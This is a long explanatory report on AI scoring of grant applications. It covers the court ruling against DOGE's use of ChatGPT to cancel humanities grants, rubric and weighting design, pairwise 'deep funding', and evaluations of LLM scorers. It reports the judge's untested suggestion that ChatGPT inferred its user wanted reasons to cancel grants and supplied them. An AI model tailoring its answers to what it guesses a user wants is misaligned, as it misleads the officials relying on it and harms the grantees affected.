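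McMahon ruled against the government on 7 May 2026. She held that DOGE had acted beyond its legal powers, because Congress had given it no authority over NEH grants and a presidential order could not supply any. She also held that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its message when it speaks for itself, but NEH grants pay for other people's scholarship and art. Having set up such a programme, the government could not withdraw money because it disliked the views it thought a project expressed, or because the previous administration had made the award.

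The constitutional guarantee of equal protection was another ground. Fox and ChatGPT had treated race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as reasons to cancel grants. Fox told lawyers that a film about the Colfax Massacre counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race."

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. McMahon held that once officials adopt a model's classifications in an official action, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes. This is probably the most important part of the ruling for other funders, because a funder that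 buys a scorer remains responsible for how the scorer applies the criteria.

Ascher (2026) concludes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that LLMs are tools and not sources of authority. He also points out that the written exchange with ChatGPT made the discrimination unusually plain, since courts rarely see such direct evidence of motive. The evidence came to light only because of the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned the prompt or any AI tool. It produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to complete the record.

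According to the American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs, the judgment declared the mass termination "unlawful, unconstitutional, ultra vires [beyond legal powers], and without legal effect." First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* adds that a permanent injunction stops the government from enforcing the termination. Some recipients may still not be paid, because the plaintiffs had asked the court to invalidate the terminations rather than award money, and McMahon noted that an order to pay might require a separate suit in the Court of Federal Claims.

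International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reported just after the ruling that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. Ascher's commentary of 2 July mentions no appeal. Even if the judgment stands, judges elsewhere may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it, because it comes from a trial-level court.

### What a better model would have fixed

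Much of the ridicule focused on the model's judgments about the whale skeleton and the Boston Pops, which were failures of method. Fox gave the model a sentence or two per application, whereas NEH's reviewers had read whole applications. He didn't define the main term or leave room for reasoning in the answer. A better model would probably have made fewer absurd judgments, and fewer still if it had been given the full applications.

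However, some of those errors came from the wording of the question. Almost anything relates "at all" to a term as broad as DEI, so yes was often a defensible literal answer. McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them. This is plausible, but nobody tested it. A simple test would have been to resubmit the same descriptions with a neutral question, such as which topics the project covers, and see whether DEI still came up.

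A more accurate model would not have fixed the criterion. It would have spared the metalwork museum but still flagged the Colfax film and the project on Chinese American veterans, probably with better-written reasons. The list would have looked more respectable but been just as discriminatory. Whether ChatGPT had labelled a project correctly made no difference to the legal claims, because the violation was cancelling the grant on the basis of that criterion. The criterion also conflicted with the statute, since Congress had told NEH to favour some of the subjects that Fox was searching for.

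DOGE had no authority to terminate the grants, because that decision belonged to NEH's chair. The terminations would therefore have been unlawful whatever model DOGE used, and even if Fox had hired a dozen historians to spend a month reading every application.

Careful review by the right person could have caught the bad method and some of the problems with the criterion. McDonald objected once he saw the reasons, but he could not enforce his objection, and a reviewer without that power is a weak safeguard.

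The ruling does not set how much human oversight AI-assisted spending decisions need, although International Business Times UK describes it as doing so. McMahon did not decide the claim that the process was arbitrary under administrative law, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear it. She treated the lack of meaningful review as evidence that DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's answers as its own.

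Ascher goes further and recommends that agencies use LLMs only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the output. The court did not recommend this. Taken strictly, his recommendation would rule out most AI triage, because nobody can fully check those judgements without doing the full review.

McMahon also accepts in the ruling that a new administration may prefer to fund different kinds of scholarship in future, within the statute and the Constitution. NEH's chair could probably publish a call for projects on the American Revolution and use a model to check whether applications fit. A prompt that gave extra marks to projects praising the Revolution might differ by only a few words, but it would be much harder to defend because it would reward a viewpoint.

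### Checking grants against a president's agenda

A temporary team made the NEH cuts, but the administration has since made political review a regular part of federal grantmaking. An executive order of August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, requires senior political appointees to check calls for applications and discretionary awards against the president's priorities. Peer reviewers' recommendations remain advisory, and appointees must use their own judgement and not routinely defer to others. Appointees who accepted whatever a model flagged would hardly be following that instruction.

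FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* covers a congressional hearing at which Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez asked Russell Vought about a tool for this kind of review. Vought runs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the president. He confirmed that OMB was working on technology, including AI, that would give it a "wider-angle lens" on the government. He said agencies would use it together with OMB and that it would not replace the officials who make the decisions. He did not think OMB had awarded a contract yet, and he said no such tool had flagged any grants.

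The health department may already be doing something similar. AI-RADAR's *HHS and Artificial Intelligence for Grant Selection* reports that since March 2025 the department has used tools from the data company Palantir and the start-up Credal AI to screen out applications aligned with DEI or "gender ideology". The short item names no source and doesn't explain who defined those terms, whether staff check the results or how many applications the tools have removed, so it's unclear whether the department has repeated the mistakes made at NEH.

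According to FedScoop, one Labor Department agency uses AI to look for anomalies, delays and compliance problems in grant documents, and to compare performance reports with the original terms of the award. An official can settle a dispute about a missed deadline by opening the file, but whether a project fits "the president's agenda" depends on who is interpreting that agenda.

CBS News' *DOJ to stop using outside experts to help vet competitive grant applicants* reports that in autumn 2026 the Justice Department will stop hiring outside specialists to score and rank applications from police forces, victims' groups and researchers, and will have its own grant staff do the work. The department calls peer review slow and outdated, and expects to save money on contractors. But one source said the main grants office had already lost several hundred employees, and it has some $3 billion in new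 grants to distribute. When staff took over the reviews temporarily in 2025, many had no relevant expertise, and sources described the process as chaotic. CBS News reports no plan to use AI, but an office with more applications and fewer people to read them is likely to be interested in using it.

There is a serious democratic argument for this. Grants carry out public policy, and voters can't remove a peer reviewer whose choices they dislike. The Justice Department's spokesperson said outside reviewers may lack insight into the administration's priorities "or a reason to pursue them". Vought told the hearing that every administration would align grants with its own policies, and that the president was elected on behalf of all Americans. The government argued similarly in the NEH lawsuit, citing a 1983 opinion in which Justice William Rehnquist called a change of administration "a perfectly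 reasonable basis" for reappraising programmes.

Rehnquist adds in his next sentence that the agency must stay "within the bounds established by Congress", a condition McMahon accused the government of leaving out. Voters elect Congress too, and Congress appropriated the money for stated purposes. According to CBS News, the scholarly associations argued in their suit that the executive has no authority to block appropriations "based on the president's own policy preferences". Jean Bruggeman, who has reviewed for the Justice Department, told CBS News that removing expertise lets officials pursue the administration's goals instead of those of Congress or victims.

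The argument also relies on elections to settle more than they can. An election can reasonably settle whether the Justice Department should spend more on burglary than on fraud, but not whether a proposed study is large enough to detect a fall in burglaries. Reviewers for the department's research institute assess technical questions like the latter. Kristina Rose, who used to run the department's office for victims of crime, thinks the institute will lose standing among scientists without these reviewers.

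The mandate argument works best for priorities that fall within the statute's purposes and that a government publishes before anyone applies. It works badly for awards already made, and worse for priorities that exist only in a prompt, since voters can't judge a policy they have never seen. Gluesenkamp Perez objected that an AI system is "neither accountable to Congress nor necessarily auditable". Vought could address at least the concern about auditing by giving Congress the prompt and the list of flagged grants.

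Political appointees could always override outside reviewers, because the reviewers' scores were not binding. During Trump's first term, the head of the Justice Department's main grants office passed over two organisations with high scores and funded two with low ones, one of which was a Nevada group called Hookers for Jesus that received $530,190. Under George W. Bush, another official funded a golf foundation's youth programme despite its low scores. People inside and outside the department could challenge these awards because the independent reviewers' scores were on file. If the scores come from staff who answer to the appointee, or from a model that follows the appointee's prompt, the appointee can get the ranking they want without overruling anyone.

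## Turning priorities into criteria and weights

Elected bodies usually state a priority in a short phrase, and members with different aims can vote for the same phrase. Officials have to define the phrase before scoring starts, or ask the members who voted for it to do so, to avoid repeating the mistake in the humanities grants case, where "DEI" was left undefined.

Suppose the county council that paid for flood protection now votes £3 million to "support rural small firms that cut emissions".

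### From seven words to a rubric

"Rural" and "small" work best as eligibility rules, which an applicant either meets or fails. Staff can check them against records before scoring begins. Innovate UK, the British government's agency for business innovation, checks eligibility first. Eligible applications then go to an official who reads only the answer about whether the project fits the competition's scope.

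Projects can "cut emissions" by different amounts, so the officials make this a scored criterion. They add feasibility, because a project that fails won't cut emissions. They also add local benefit, because they assume that by "rural" the councillors meant projects should benefit rural areas as well as be located in them.

| Step | What the officials write |
|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | Fewer than 50 employees; main site outside any town of more than 10,000 people |
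| Scored criteria | Emissions cut, feasibility, local benefit |
| Score descriptions for emissions | 5: cuts the firm's yearly emissions by at least 40%; 4: by at least 30%; 3: by at least 20%; 2: by at least 10%; 1: by less, or gives no figures that staff can check |
| Evidence to look for | Twelve months of fuel and power bills; the supplier's figures for the new equipment |

Score descriptions work better when they refer to facts rather than to how an application reads. In the British government's *Research and Innovation Organisations Infrastructure Fund scoring matrix*, a bid earns 1 if its link to the organisation's scientific objectives is unclear, and the description of a 2 begins with "some reference" to those objectives. An applicant can get much of the way from 1 to 2 by adding a sentence about those objectives, which a bid written with an LLM will almost always include.

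Even factual descriptions can contain a policy choice. On the council's scale, a bakery that cuts 4 of its 8 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year scores 5, while a sawmill that cuts 60 of its 300 tonnes scores 3, although it saves fifteen times as much. Scoring by tonnes rather than by percentage would reverse the order. The council's seven words don't favour either method, so councillors should choose.

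| Word | For the council to decide | For officials to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Whether to pay for cuts that a firm would have made anyway | What a firm must show about its finances |
| Rural | Whether an address is enough, or the area must benefit too | Which map to use |
| Small | Whether a subsidiary of a large group counts | Which payroll records to accept |
| Cut | Percentages or tonnes, and whether shrinking the business counts | How to estimate a missing month |
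| Emissions | The firm's own, or its suppliers' and customers' as well | How to convert litres of diesel into carbon dioxide |

A rough test of whether a choice is political or technical is whether two councillors from different parties might want different answers. This test can miss technical choices that unintentionally exclude people. For example, if officials count employees in August, a fruit farm with 12 permanent staff and 60 seasonal pickers no longer counts as a small firm. Officials should therefore tell councillors which kinds of firm each technical choice would exclude.

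Feasibility needs the same attention, even though it sounds like a neutral test of competence. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a proposal to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers with one about a widely used English-language system. The English project already has data, measures and early results, so a panel could reasonably call it more feasible. But if readiness keeps deciding the competition, the lack of past research on the smaller language will keep holding back new research. Similarly, if the council requires three contractors' quotes for a 5 on feasibility, a workshop an hour from the nearest contractor will score badly because it is rural.

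The rubric should also identify any information that should not count toward the score. Innovate UK's *Women In Innovation Awards 2025/26 Assessors Guidance* labels the applicant's location "not scored". If an AI does the scoring, ordinary code can remove such a field before the model receives the application.

### Where US agencies set their criteria

A condition can easily end up outside the official criteria. US federal agencies announce competitive grants in notices of funding opportunity, which must contain a programme description, review criteria, restrictions and eligibility requirements. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected 40,514 of these notices from 2009 to 2024, excluding defence and intelligence agencies, to see how agencies govern grantees' use of AI. Agencies are meant to explain how they will judge applicants in the review criteria, which some write as a rubric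 with points, but they also place expectations in the programme description.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology's Point Cloud City grant paid for indoor maps made with lasers. In the grant description, the agency told applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely and notify people in the buildings. Its review criteria gave points for understanding "the program goals" but did not repeat those expectations, so applicants had to infer that laser safety might affect their score. Bateyko and Levy argue that such passages become conditions in practice when the description uses "must" or "shall" and reviewers award points for meeting the programme's objectives. Agencies can then lose track of their own rules and enforce them unevenly.

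The pattern was similar for AI. Of 407 notices that concerned AI, 109 suggested it as a tool for the project, most often in the description, but only nine contained criteria or conditions specific to AI.

Anyone building a scorer has to decide which parts of such a notice to put in the prompt. If the prompt includes only the review criteria, it will leave out laser safety. If it includes the whole notice, the model has to infer which sentences carry points, and its answer may vary between applications. It is safer for officials to move every condition that matters into the rubric before the call opens and label everything else as background.

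### What the weights decide

The usual way to combine criterion scores is a weighted sum, the calculation that gave Mill Lane its 3.2. In the new scheme, application A scores 5 for emissions, 3 for feasibility and 2 for local benefit, while application B scores 3, 3 and 5. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, A's total is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.8.

| Weights for emissions, feasibility and local benefit | A (5, 3, 2) | B (3, 3, 5) | Higher total |
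|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 3.8 | 3.4 | A |
| 30, 30, 40 | 3.2 | 3.8 | B |
| Equal | 3.33 | 3.67 | B |

Changing the weights can change the winner even when every criterion score stays the same. If feasibility stays at 30%, A and B tie when emissions are weighted at 42% and local benefit at 28%. The council funds the firm that cuts more carbon if the weight on emissions is above 42%, and the firm that does more for its village if it is below. Setting the weights is therefore a policy choice, and the council should vote on them.

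Councillors may find it hard to say whether emissions deserve a weight of 50%. It is easier to ask them how many points for local benefit they would give up for one extra point for emissions. With weights of 50 for emissions and 20 for local benefit, one extra point for emissions makes up for losing two and a half points for local benefit.

Funders differ in how openly they make this choice. The marking scheme for one British government call, *Annex F*, gives 35% to the proposed activity, 25% to relevance, and 20% each to benefit to the UK and to management. The Maximising UK Adaptation to Climate Change Hub told applicants in its *Assessment criteria* (2025) that the criteria "will not be weighted". Adding up unweighted scores still gives every criterion the same weight, which in the council's example is enough for B to win. UKRI plans to trial weighted criteria. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges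 of grant assessment reform*, expects the trial to combine several approaches, so it probably won't settle on one model.

The published weights can also mislead if scores vary more on some criteria than on others. Suppose the standard deviation of scores is 0.3 for emissions and 1.0 for local benefit, and the weights are 50% and 20%. A difference of one standard deviation then changes the total by 0.15 for emissions and 0.20 for local benefit. Local benefit therefore affects the ranking more, despite having less than half the weight. LLMs can make this worse by giving many applications similar scores, as Gemma 3 did on UKRI's proposals, particularly if they do this more on some criteria than on others.

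A weighted sum lets a strong score make up for a weak one, which is wrong for some conditions. If the council requires at least 3 for local benefit, A fails under any weights. But this threshold would also reject an application scoring 5, 5 and 2, whose total under the first set of weights is 4.4, and admit one scoring 3, 3 and 3. Thresholds suit legal requirements and faults that no other strength can make up for, such as missing planning permission for a wind turbine. They also work better on facts than on a model's scores, because a score that varies between 2 and 3 from run to run would make eligibility depend on chance.

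Funders don't always make clear whether a condition is a threshold or a factor in the score. Bateyko and Levy found that a State Department bureau at first described AI projects as "not typically considered competitive", then later wrote that programmes "must not" focus on AI without a clear strategic application for human rights. The later wording sets a threshold, but the earlier wording could mean either a low score or certain rejection, so someone turning it into instructions for a scorer would have to guess.

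Goals for the whole set of awards, such as spreading the money across the county, need a separate rule. According to Innovate UK's *General guidance*, the agency picks applicants for interview based on both their written score and how they fit its portfolio.

### Ten criteria, one judgement

Assessors can score an application on several criteria and still make only one overall judgement. Innovate UK began redesigning its assessment questions, criteria and scores in 2017, having used broadly the same ones since the early 2000s. *Rebuilding the Assessment System* (Salter and Salandra, 2026) gives an insider account of that work, including an audit of 34,869 assessor evaluations. The audit found little sign of favouritism by location, gender or other characteristics, but scores on the ten criteria were functioning as a single judgement. Weighting the criteria equally was also a design choice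 that affected which projects won funding.

These two findings seem to conflict. If an assessor gave every application the same score on all ten criteria, the weights could not matter at all. The scores were presumably close together but not identical. With n criteria of equal spread, any two of which correlate at r, totals under equal weights and totals under another set of weights w correlate at

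√[(r + (1 − r)/n) / (r + (1 − r)Σw²)].

If an elected body raises the weight of one of ten criteria from 10% to 40% and shrinks the other nine equally, the effect on the ranking depends on r, the correlation between scores on any two criteria. For an illustrative r of 0.3, the old and new totals correlate at about 0.92. For an r of 0.8, they correlate at about 0.99, so only a few applications swap places, though some of those swaps may fall at the funding line and change who wins. The elected body could therefore quadruple the weight on its main priority and see almost the same firms win, if assessors were not judging that priority separately from the other criteria.

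An applicant's scores on different criteria may be close because a well-run firm can have a better idea, a better plan and better accounts than its rivals. They may also be close because of the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every individual score. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't prove careless assessment.

Old scores are of limited use for training a model if past assessors let one overall impression shape their scores on every criterion. A model trained on those scores could learn to do the same. It would then agree well with past assessors on "feasibility" without having assessed feasibility. A model that did assess each criterion separately might agree with them less, and so look worse when tested against their scores. A model trained on old totals or award decisions would also learn the old equal weights, even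 if the elected body had since voted for different ones.

One way to test whether criteria are scored separately is to take a strong application and delete only its delivery plan. The feasibility score should drop while the other scores stay roughly the same. Funders also need people to score some applications afresh under the new rubric. Innovate UK did this when it had assessors re-evaluate applications under its new framework, which has five areas: why, what, how, commercial intent, and finance and value for money. Most of the 15 agencies it compared itself with used four or five criteria. Assessors and applicants broadly welcomed the change, though their approval doesn't show that assessors now judge the five areas separately.

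Old scores are also out of date because of generative AI. Four in five Innovate UK applicants now use it to prepare their bids, according to Salter and Salandra. If a clear, complete application used to indicate a capable team, a model trained on those scores will give high marks for something that now takes little effort to produce.

### Written rules or sample judgements

Funders could convey priorities through examples instead of writing a rubric. People judge a sample of cases, and the funder fits a model to their judgements or picks the model that best predicts them. The community around Ethereum, a blockchain network built on open-source software, has tried this under the name "deep funding". *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, a post by the Ethereum Foundation's lead on AI and public goods, compares the idea to a teacher who grades 100 of 1,000 assignments and leaves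 the rest to AI.

In the trial run, experts made about 700 comparisons among 45 software projects. They chose the more valuable project in each pair and estimated how many times more valuable it was. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains that developers entered 30 models and the organisers divided the money according to the winning model's predictions. This approach can capture preferences that experts find hard to put into words, and the experts don't have to invent percentages.

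This approach hides the reasons for a decision. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a competitor called duemelin describes relying on the competition's data and scoring formula "instead of trying to guess what jurors are thinking". That is a sensible way to win, but it gives a rejected applicant no explanation. Another entrant in the same source had nine LLMs make 612 comparisons in place of the jurors, and these predicted the jurors' choices quite well. The LLMs may have shared the jurors' general sense of which software matters, but that doesn't mean they would pick up a specific priority such as support for rural firms.

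Fitting also hides disagreement. Suppose one juror rates project P four times as valuable as Q, and another rates Q twice as valuable as P. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, these answers are +2 and −1. Their average is 0.5, so the fitted model values P at about 1.4 times Q, which neither juror believes. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg reports that real jurors disagreed about which project should rank higher 40% of the time. Their median estimate was a fivefold difference, but the best-fitting values implied a median of only 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated, but some of the gap may come from opposing answers cancelling out.

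Jurors disagree more when the projects they compare are similar. When two jurors compared the same pair, they chose the same project 89% of the time in a varied group but only 63% among similar, established projects, according to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025). Choosing at random would give 50%. The samples were small (28 and 60 pairs), but disagreement matters most near the funding line, where applications are also likely to be similar in quality.

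One extreme answer can also shift a large share of the funding. A juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as the coding tool Remix, and after fitting, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding. The interface gave the juror no way to foresee this. Niemerg's replacement interface shows jurors an AI model's preferred choice and multiplier beside each comparison. Jurors found this helpful, but it makes their answers weaker evidence of whether a model agrees with people.

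It is harder to tell who controls the outcome in this system. A committee of three decides which jurors' comparisons count in the next round, which is worth $350,000. Developers built the trial's winning model to divide money among established projects, but organisers then also used it as a cutoff for new ones. Of 201 new projects, 80 passed, and staff then removed some of those by hand.

A written rubric can hide how applications are actually judged. An applicant reading Innovate UK's ten criteria could not have known that assessors were in effect making a single judgement. Drafters may also agree on a phrase such as "strong local benefit" without noticing that they mean different things by it, and a model may apply it in a way that none of them intended.

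The rubric is still the better place for priorities when public money is involved, because councillors can debate weights of 50, 30 and 20 but not the parameters of a fitted model. Sample judgements are more useful for testing the rubric. *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* suggests checking which set of weights agrees most with jurors' pairwise choices. Councillors could choose the better application in each of 40 pairs of past applications without seeing scores, and officials could count how often the weighted totals favour the same application. Frequent mismatches would mean that the weights are wrong or that councillors care about something missing from the rubric.

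### Testing the rubric and freezing it

Before a call opens, three or four officials should independently score the same 30 or so past applications with the draft rubric. The sample should include many close cases, since almost any rubric produces agreement on the obvious ones. Officials should compare scores criterion by criterion, because two people can reach the same total for opposite reasons. They should resolve each disagreement by changing the rubric's wording, because a private understanding among themselves would not reach the model or the applicants.

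For the council's scheme, the emissions scores might look like this:

| Hard case | Three officials' scores | Who settles it | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joinery cut emissions 45% by closing a production line | 5, 5, 1 | Council | Count emissions per unit of output |
| A dairy has bills for only seven months | 4, 2, 1 | Officials | Accept six months or more if they include winter |
| A pub's landlord owns the boiler and pays for the heating | 4, 3, 1 | Council | Count heating that the firm uses, whoever pays |

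These cases go into the rubric as worked examples for both people and the model. The officials then score a fresh sample, because a rubric revised around 30 applications may work only for those 30. Someone from outside the office should score it with them, since colleagues can misread a criterion in the same way.

The council should approve the definitions, thresholds and weights, preferably after seeing which past applications would win or lose under each option. The head of the grants office can approve the score descriptions and evidence lists. The approved rubric gets a version number, which the scorer attaches to every score. The funder publishes that version with the call for applications and does not change it until the awards are final.

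Many funders keep more freedom than this. The climate adaptation hub, for example, reserved "the right to modify the assessment process as needed". Some flexibility is reasonable when a reviewer falls ill or a deadline moves. But if the criteria or weights can change after applications arrive, an official who has read A and B could make B win by moving 20 percentage points from emissions to local benefit. If the rubric contains a real mistake, the funder should publish a corrected version with the reason, let applicants amend anything the correction affects, and rescore every application.

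## Building the scorer

Once the rubric is final, the funder or its supplier can build a scorer that applies it. An error at any step, from reading the files to adding up the scores, can change the result, and the applicant can't see where it happened.

### From a PDF to a stored score

The pipeline starts by extracting text and tables. Applications arrive as forms, PDFs, spreadsheets and scans, and conversion tends to damage tables and lose anything stored only as an image. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, ran real British research proposals through a conversion program, then restored the lost links by hand. Project timelines were often images, so the team rewrote them as text tables. A funder with 5,000 applications can't repair each one this way, so it would do better to collect budgets and timelines in form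 fields.

The software then selects evidence for each criterion. *SAGE* (Varapaev, Chetvergov et al., 2026) describes a scorer tested with a foundation that funds nonprofit projects. For each part of the rubric, the scorer searches a fixed list of sources, starting with certain sections of the form and then adding attachments and summaries of linked pages. This keeps the prompt short and bases every applicant's budget score on the same kinds of document. But the list can leave out relevant evidence. If a bakery puts its boiler supplier's quote in a covering letter, and the list for feasibility doesn't include letters, the scorer will treat the quote as missing. The system records the selected passages separately from the model's answer, so staff can check whether the model received the quote.

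The instructions that go with those passages should leave the model little room for interpretation. SAGE's prompt defines the criterion, gives a checklist and scoring rules, specifies what counts as evidence and how to format the answer, and forbids outside assumptions. Rules that cap a score are also useful. *FundingClaw* (2026), a study of software that writes proposals for China's national science foundation, told its human reviewers to give at most 2 out of 5 to a proposal that claims a new idea without comparing it with existing work. The council's emissions scale similarly gives a 1 to a firm with no checkable figures.

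For each check, the model should return an exact quotation, "not found" or "file unreadable". Without the "not found" option, it may infer a delivery plan from the applicant's good intentions. "Not found" must also be kept separate from evidence against the applicant, because a firm that doesn't mention planning permission is in a different position from one that was refused it. If the answer is "file unreadable", the application should go to a member of staff.

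The model scores each check, and ordinary code combines the scores in a weighted sum, which an auditor can recalculate. The funder still has to decide how to score a part marked "not found", because ignoring missing parts would reward firms for leaving out their weakest section. Suppose feasibility consists of an installation plan (60%) and an upkeep plan (40%), and a firm scores 4 for installation but says nothing about upkeep. If the code counts the missing part as 1, the firm gets 2.8. If the code drops the missing part and counts the installation plan as 100%, the firm gets 4.0, which is more than the 3.2 it would get by including a weak upkeep plan that scored 2.

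The scorer should store everything it used and produced: the original file, the extracted text, the selected passages, the full prompt, the model version and settings, the raw answer and each score. Storage is cheap, and staff can't reconstruct most of this later.

### Three designs and 42 planted faults

The largest design choice is how much of the application the model gets at once. Thorne and colleagues compared three designs on six proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI. They damaged the documents in 42 ways and checked whether the reviews mentioned the damage. They inflated budgets (for example, £55,000 for travel), removed key staff, stretched timelines past the call's limit and replaced exact participant numbers with "many".

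All three designs used GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download:

- In the single pass, the model received the guidance, the call and the whole proposal together, often more than 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).
- In section-by-section review, it assessed four groups of sections separately: the scientific plan, the team, the costs and the ethics.
- In the council of personas, it wrote five reviews in different roles, such as cost analyst and methodological sceptic. It then ranked the reviews without knowing which role had written each, and a "chair" combined them.

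Three other models judged whether each review had identified the planted fault, and the team checked a sample of 50 verdicts by hand. The reviews caught only 21.2% of the faults overall. The table shows average detection on a scale from 0 to 1, with half credit for a vague mention. The rates for each kind of fault are calculated from the published counts.

| | Single pass | Section by section | Council |
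|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the call | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Funding | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Timeline | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Impact | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Team's competence | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Clarity | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| All faults, as reported | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Repeat reliability | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The last row is the intraclass correlation. When a scorer rates the same proposals several times, its scores vary partly because the proposals differ and partly because the runs differ. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from the proposals:

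ICC = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance between runs + leftover error).

In the single pass, differences between proposals contributed 0.13 to the variance in scores and noise contributed 0.80, so the ICC is 0.13 / 0.93, or 0.14. An applicant's score would depend much more on the run than on the proposal. Section-by-section review raised the ICC to 0.50, but half the variance was still noise. It used less than twice as many tokens as the single pass, whereas averaging two single-pass scores would use twice as many and raise the ICC only to about 0.25.

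The council used about eight times as many tokens as the single pass at the same effort setting and did no better. This may be because its five personas were the same model with the same long document. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a project that would instead divide the scoring among specialist agents, each a model with its own instructions and a criterion to score, such as originality. The project was due to produce a blueprint by October 2026.

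Section-by-section review may have done better partly because it produced about five times as much output as the single pass, which gave it more chances to mention a fault. It also scored proposals about 1.2 points lower on the six-point scale. Experienced reviewers tended to agree less with the models' criticisms than with their praise, so some of the extra criticism was probably unfounded. A funder that repeats this test should also count how often the scorer reports a fault in the undamaged proposal.

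The result for fit needs careful interpretation because the team planted those faults in the calls rather than in the proposals. Adding a new cross-disciplinary requirement to a call was one of the easiest changes to catch, at 0.70. Thorne and colleagues suspect that models have seen many calls in training and so detect unusual ones easily. Another possible reason is that an explicit requirement gives the model something specific to look for. If so, funders can improve detection by writing clearer calls.

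The failure on clarity is more serious than the name suggests, because the team counted the removal of methods and figures, as well as undefined acronyms, as damage to clarity. A scorer that overlooks missing methods or figures may give credit for a plan that the applicant never wrote. No design ever caught an undefined acronym, apparently because models work out the meaning, though a funder might welcome that tolerance towards applicants who write badly.

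Thorne and colleagues call the study exploratory because all six proposals came from computer scientists at one university and they tested only one family of models. I trust the comparison between designs more than the rates, because a stronger model might well improve those.

### SAGE: 228 checks per rubric

SAGE divides the work much more finely, breaking 8 criteria into 37 subcriteria and 228 checks, such as whether the budget matches the planned activities and whether the expected results are measurable. The team designed the checks using 849 past applications and 2,547 expert reviews. Each check produces a record with a score, a confidence level, the evidence and a recommendation. In one invented example, the budget lists staff and materials but gives no cost per unit, so the record marks the check as partly supported and suggests asking the applicant for the missing assumptions. An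 expert can then accept the record, dispute it or change the score.

The trial covered 35 applications and used about 85 requests per application to a model from the Qwen family. At 34 seconds per request, one application would take about 48 minutes if the requests ran one after another.

Varapaev and colleagues first compared SAGE's totals with the 105 reviews from the original competition, three per application. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.49, and the rank correlation was 0.41. SAGE's scores were also higher than the experts', by an average of 0.57 points out of 5. The paper doesn't report how well the three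 experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell whether 0.29 is poor or about as good as agreement between human reviewers.

In the second round, the foundation's reviewers read SAGE's drafts and then scored the same applications criterion by criterion. Kappa rose to 0.58. A simpler system that sent one request per criterion and used only the application form reached 0.33 against the same reviewers.

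This comparison favours SAGE, because the reviewers had read its drafts but not the simpler system's. SAGE could also use attachments. The original 105 reviews would have been a fairer standard for both systems, but the paper reports only SAGE's agreement with them. Agreement on individual criteria also suggests that the drafts influenced the reviewers. Kappa for organisational capacity rose from 0.02 in the first round to 0.55 in the second, and kappa for practical experience rose from 0.03 to 0.46. Reviewers may have applied the rubric more carefully the second time, but people also tend to shift their judgements towards a draft they have just read.

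The records may be more useful than the scores. The team extracted 1,584 claims from SAGE's comments and used a model to match them with what the reviewers wrote. Reviewers confirmed 51.2% of the claims, disputed 18.6% and did not address 30.2%. That is about eight disputed claims per application, even though the reviewers had the draft in front of them. Typical errors included using evidence from one criterion to justify another, misreading budget figures and giving too much credit for good intentions. Code could catch some of the budget errors by recalculating the figures. A person would have to catch the rest, and checking about 45 claims per application at a minute each would take three-quarters of an hour.

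### A tournament at Stanford

A funder can also have the model compare applications with one another. Stanford Impact Labs, a grantmaker at Stanford University, receives over 70 letters of interest a year, and generalist reviewers shortlist about 15. The organisation's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system in which several agents each prepare part of the analysis, including a literature review and assessments from academic and practical perspectives. A final agent receives two proposals with all this material, picks the stronger and explains why. The organisation ran more than a thousand of these comparisons.

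It turned the results into a ranking with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If proposals A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each match, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, with larger changes for more surprising results. In a common version with a maximum change of 32 points, a proposal rated 1400 has a 24% chance of beating one rated 1600 and gains about 24 points if it wins.

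Comparing two proposals is easier than giving one an absolute score, according to *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025). But comparing every pair of N proposals takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 2,415 for 70 proposals and about 12.5 million for 5,000. Elo ratings can rank proposals from a fraction of those comparisons, so a large funder would need to choose which ones to run.

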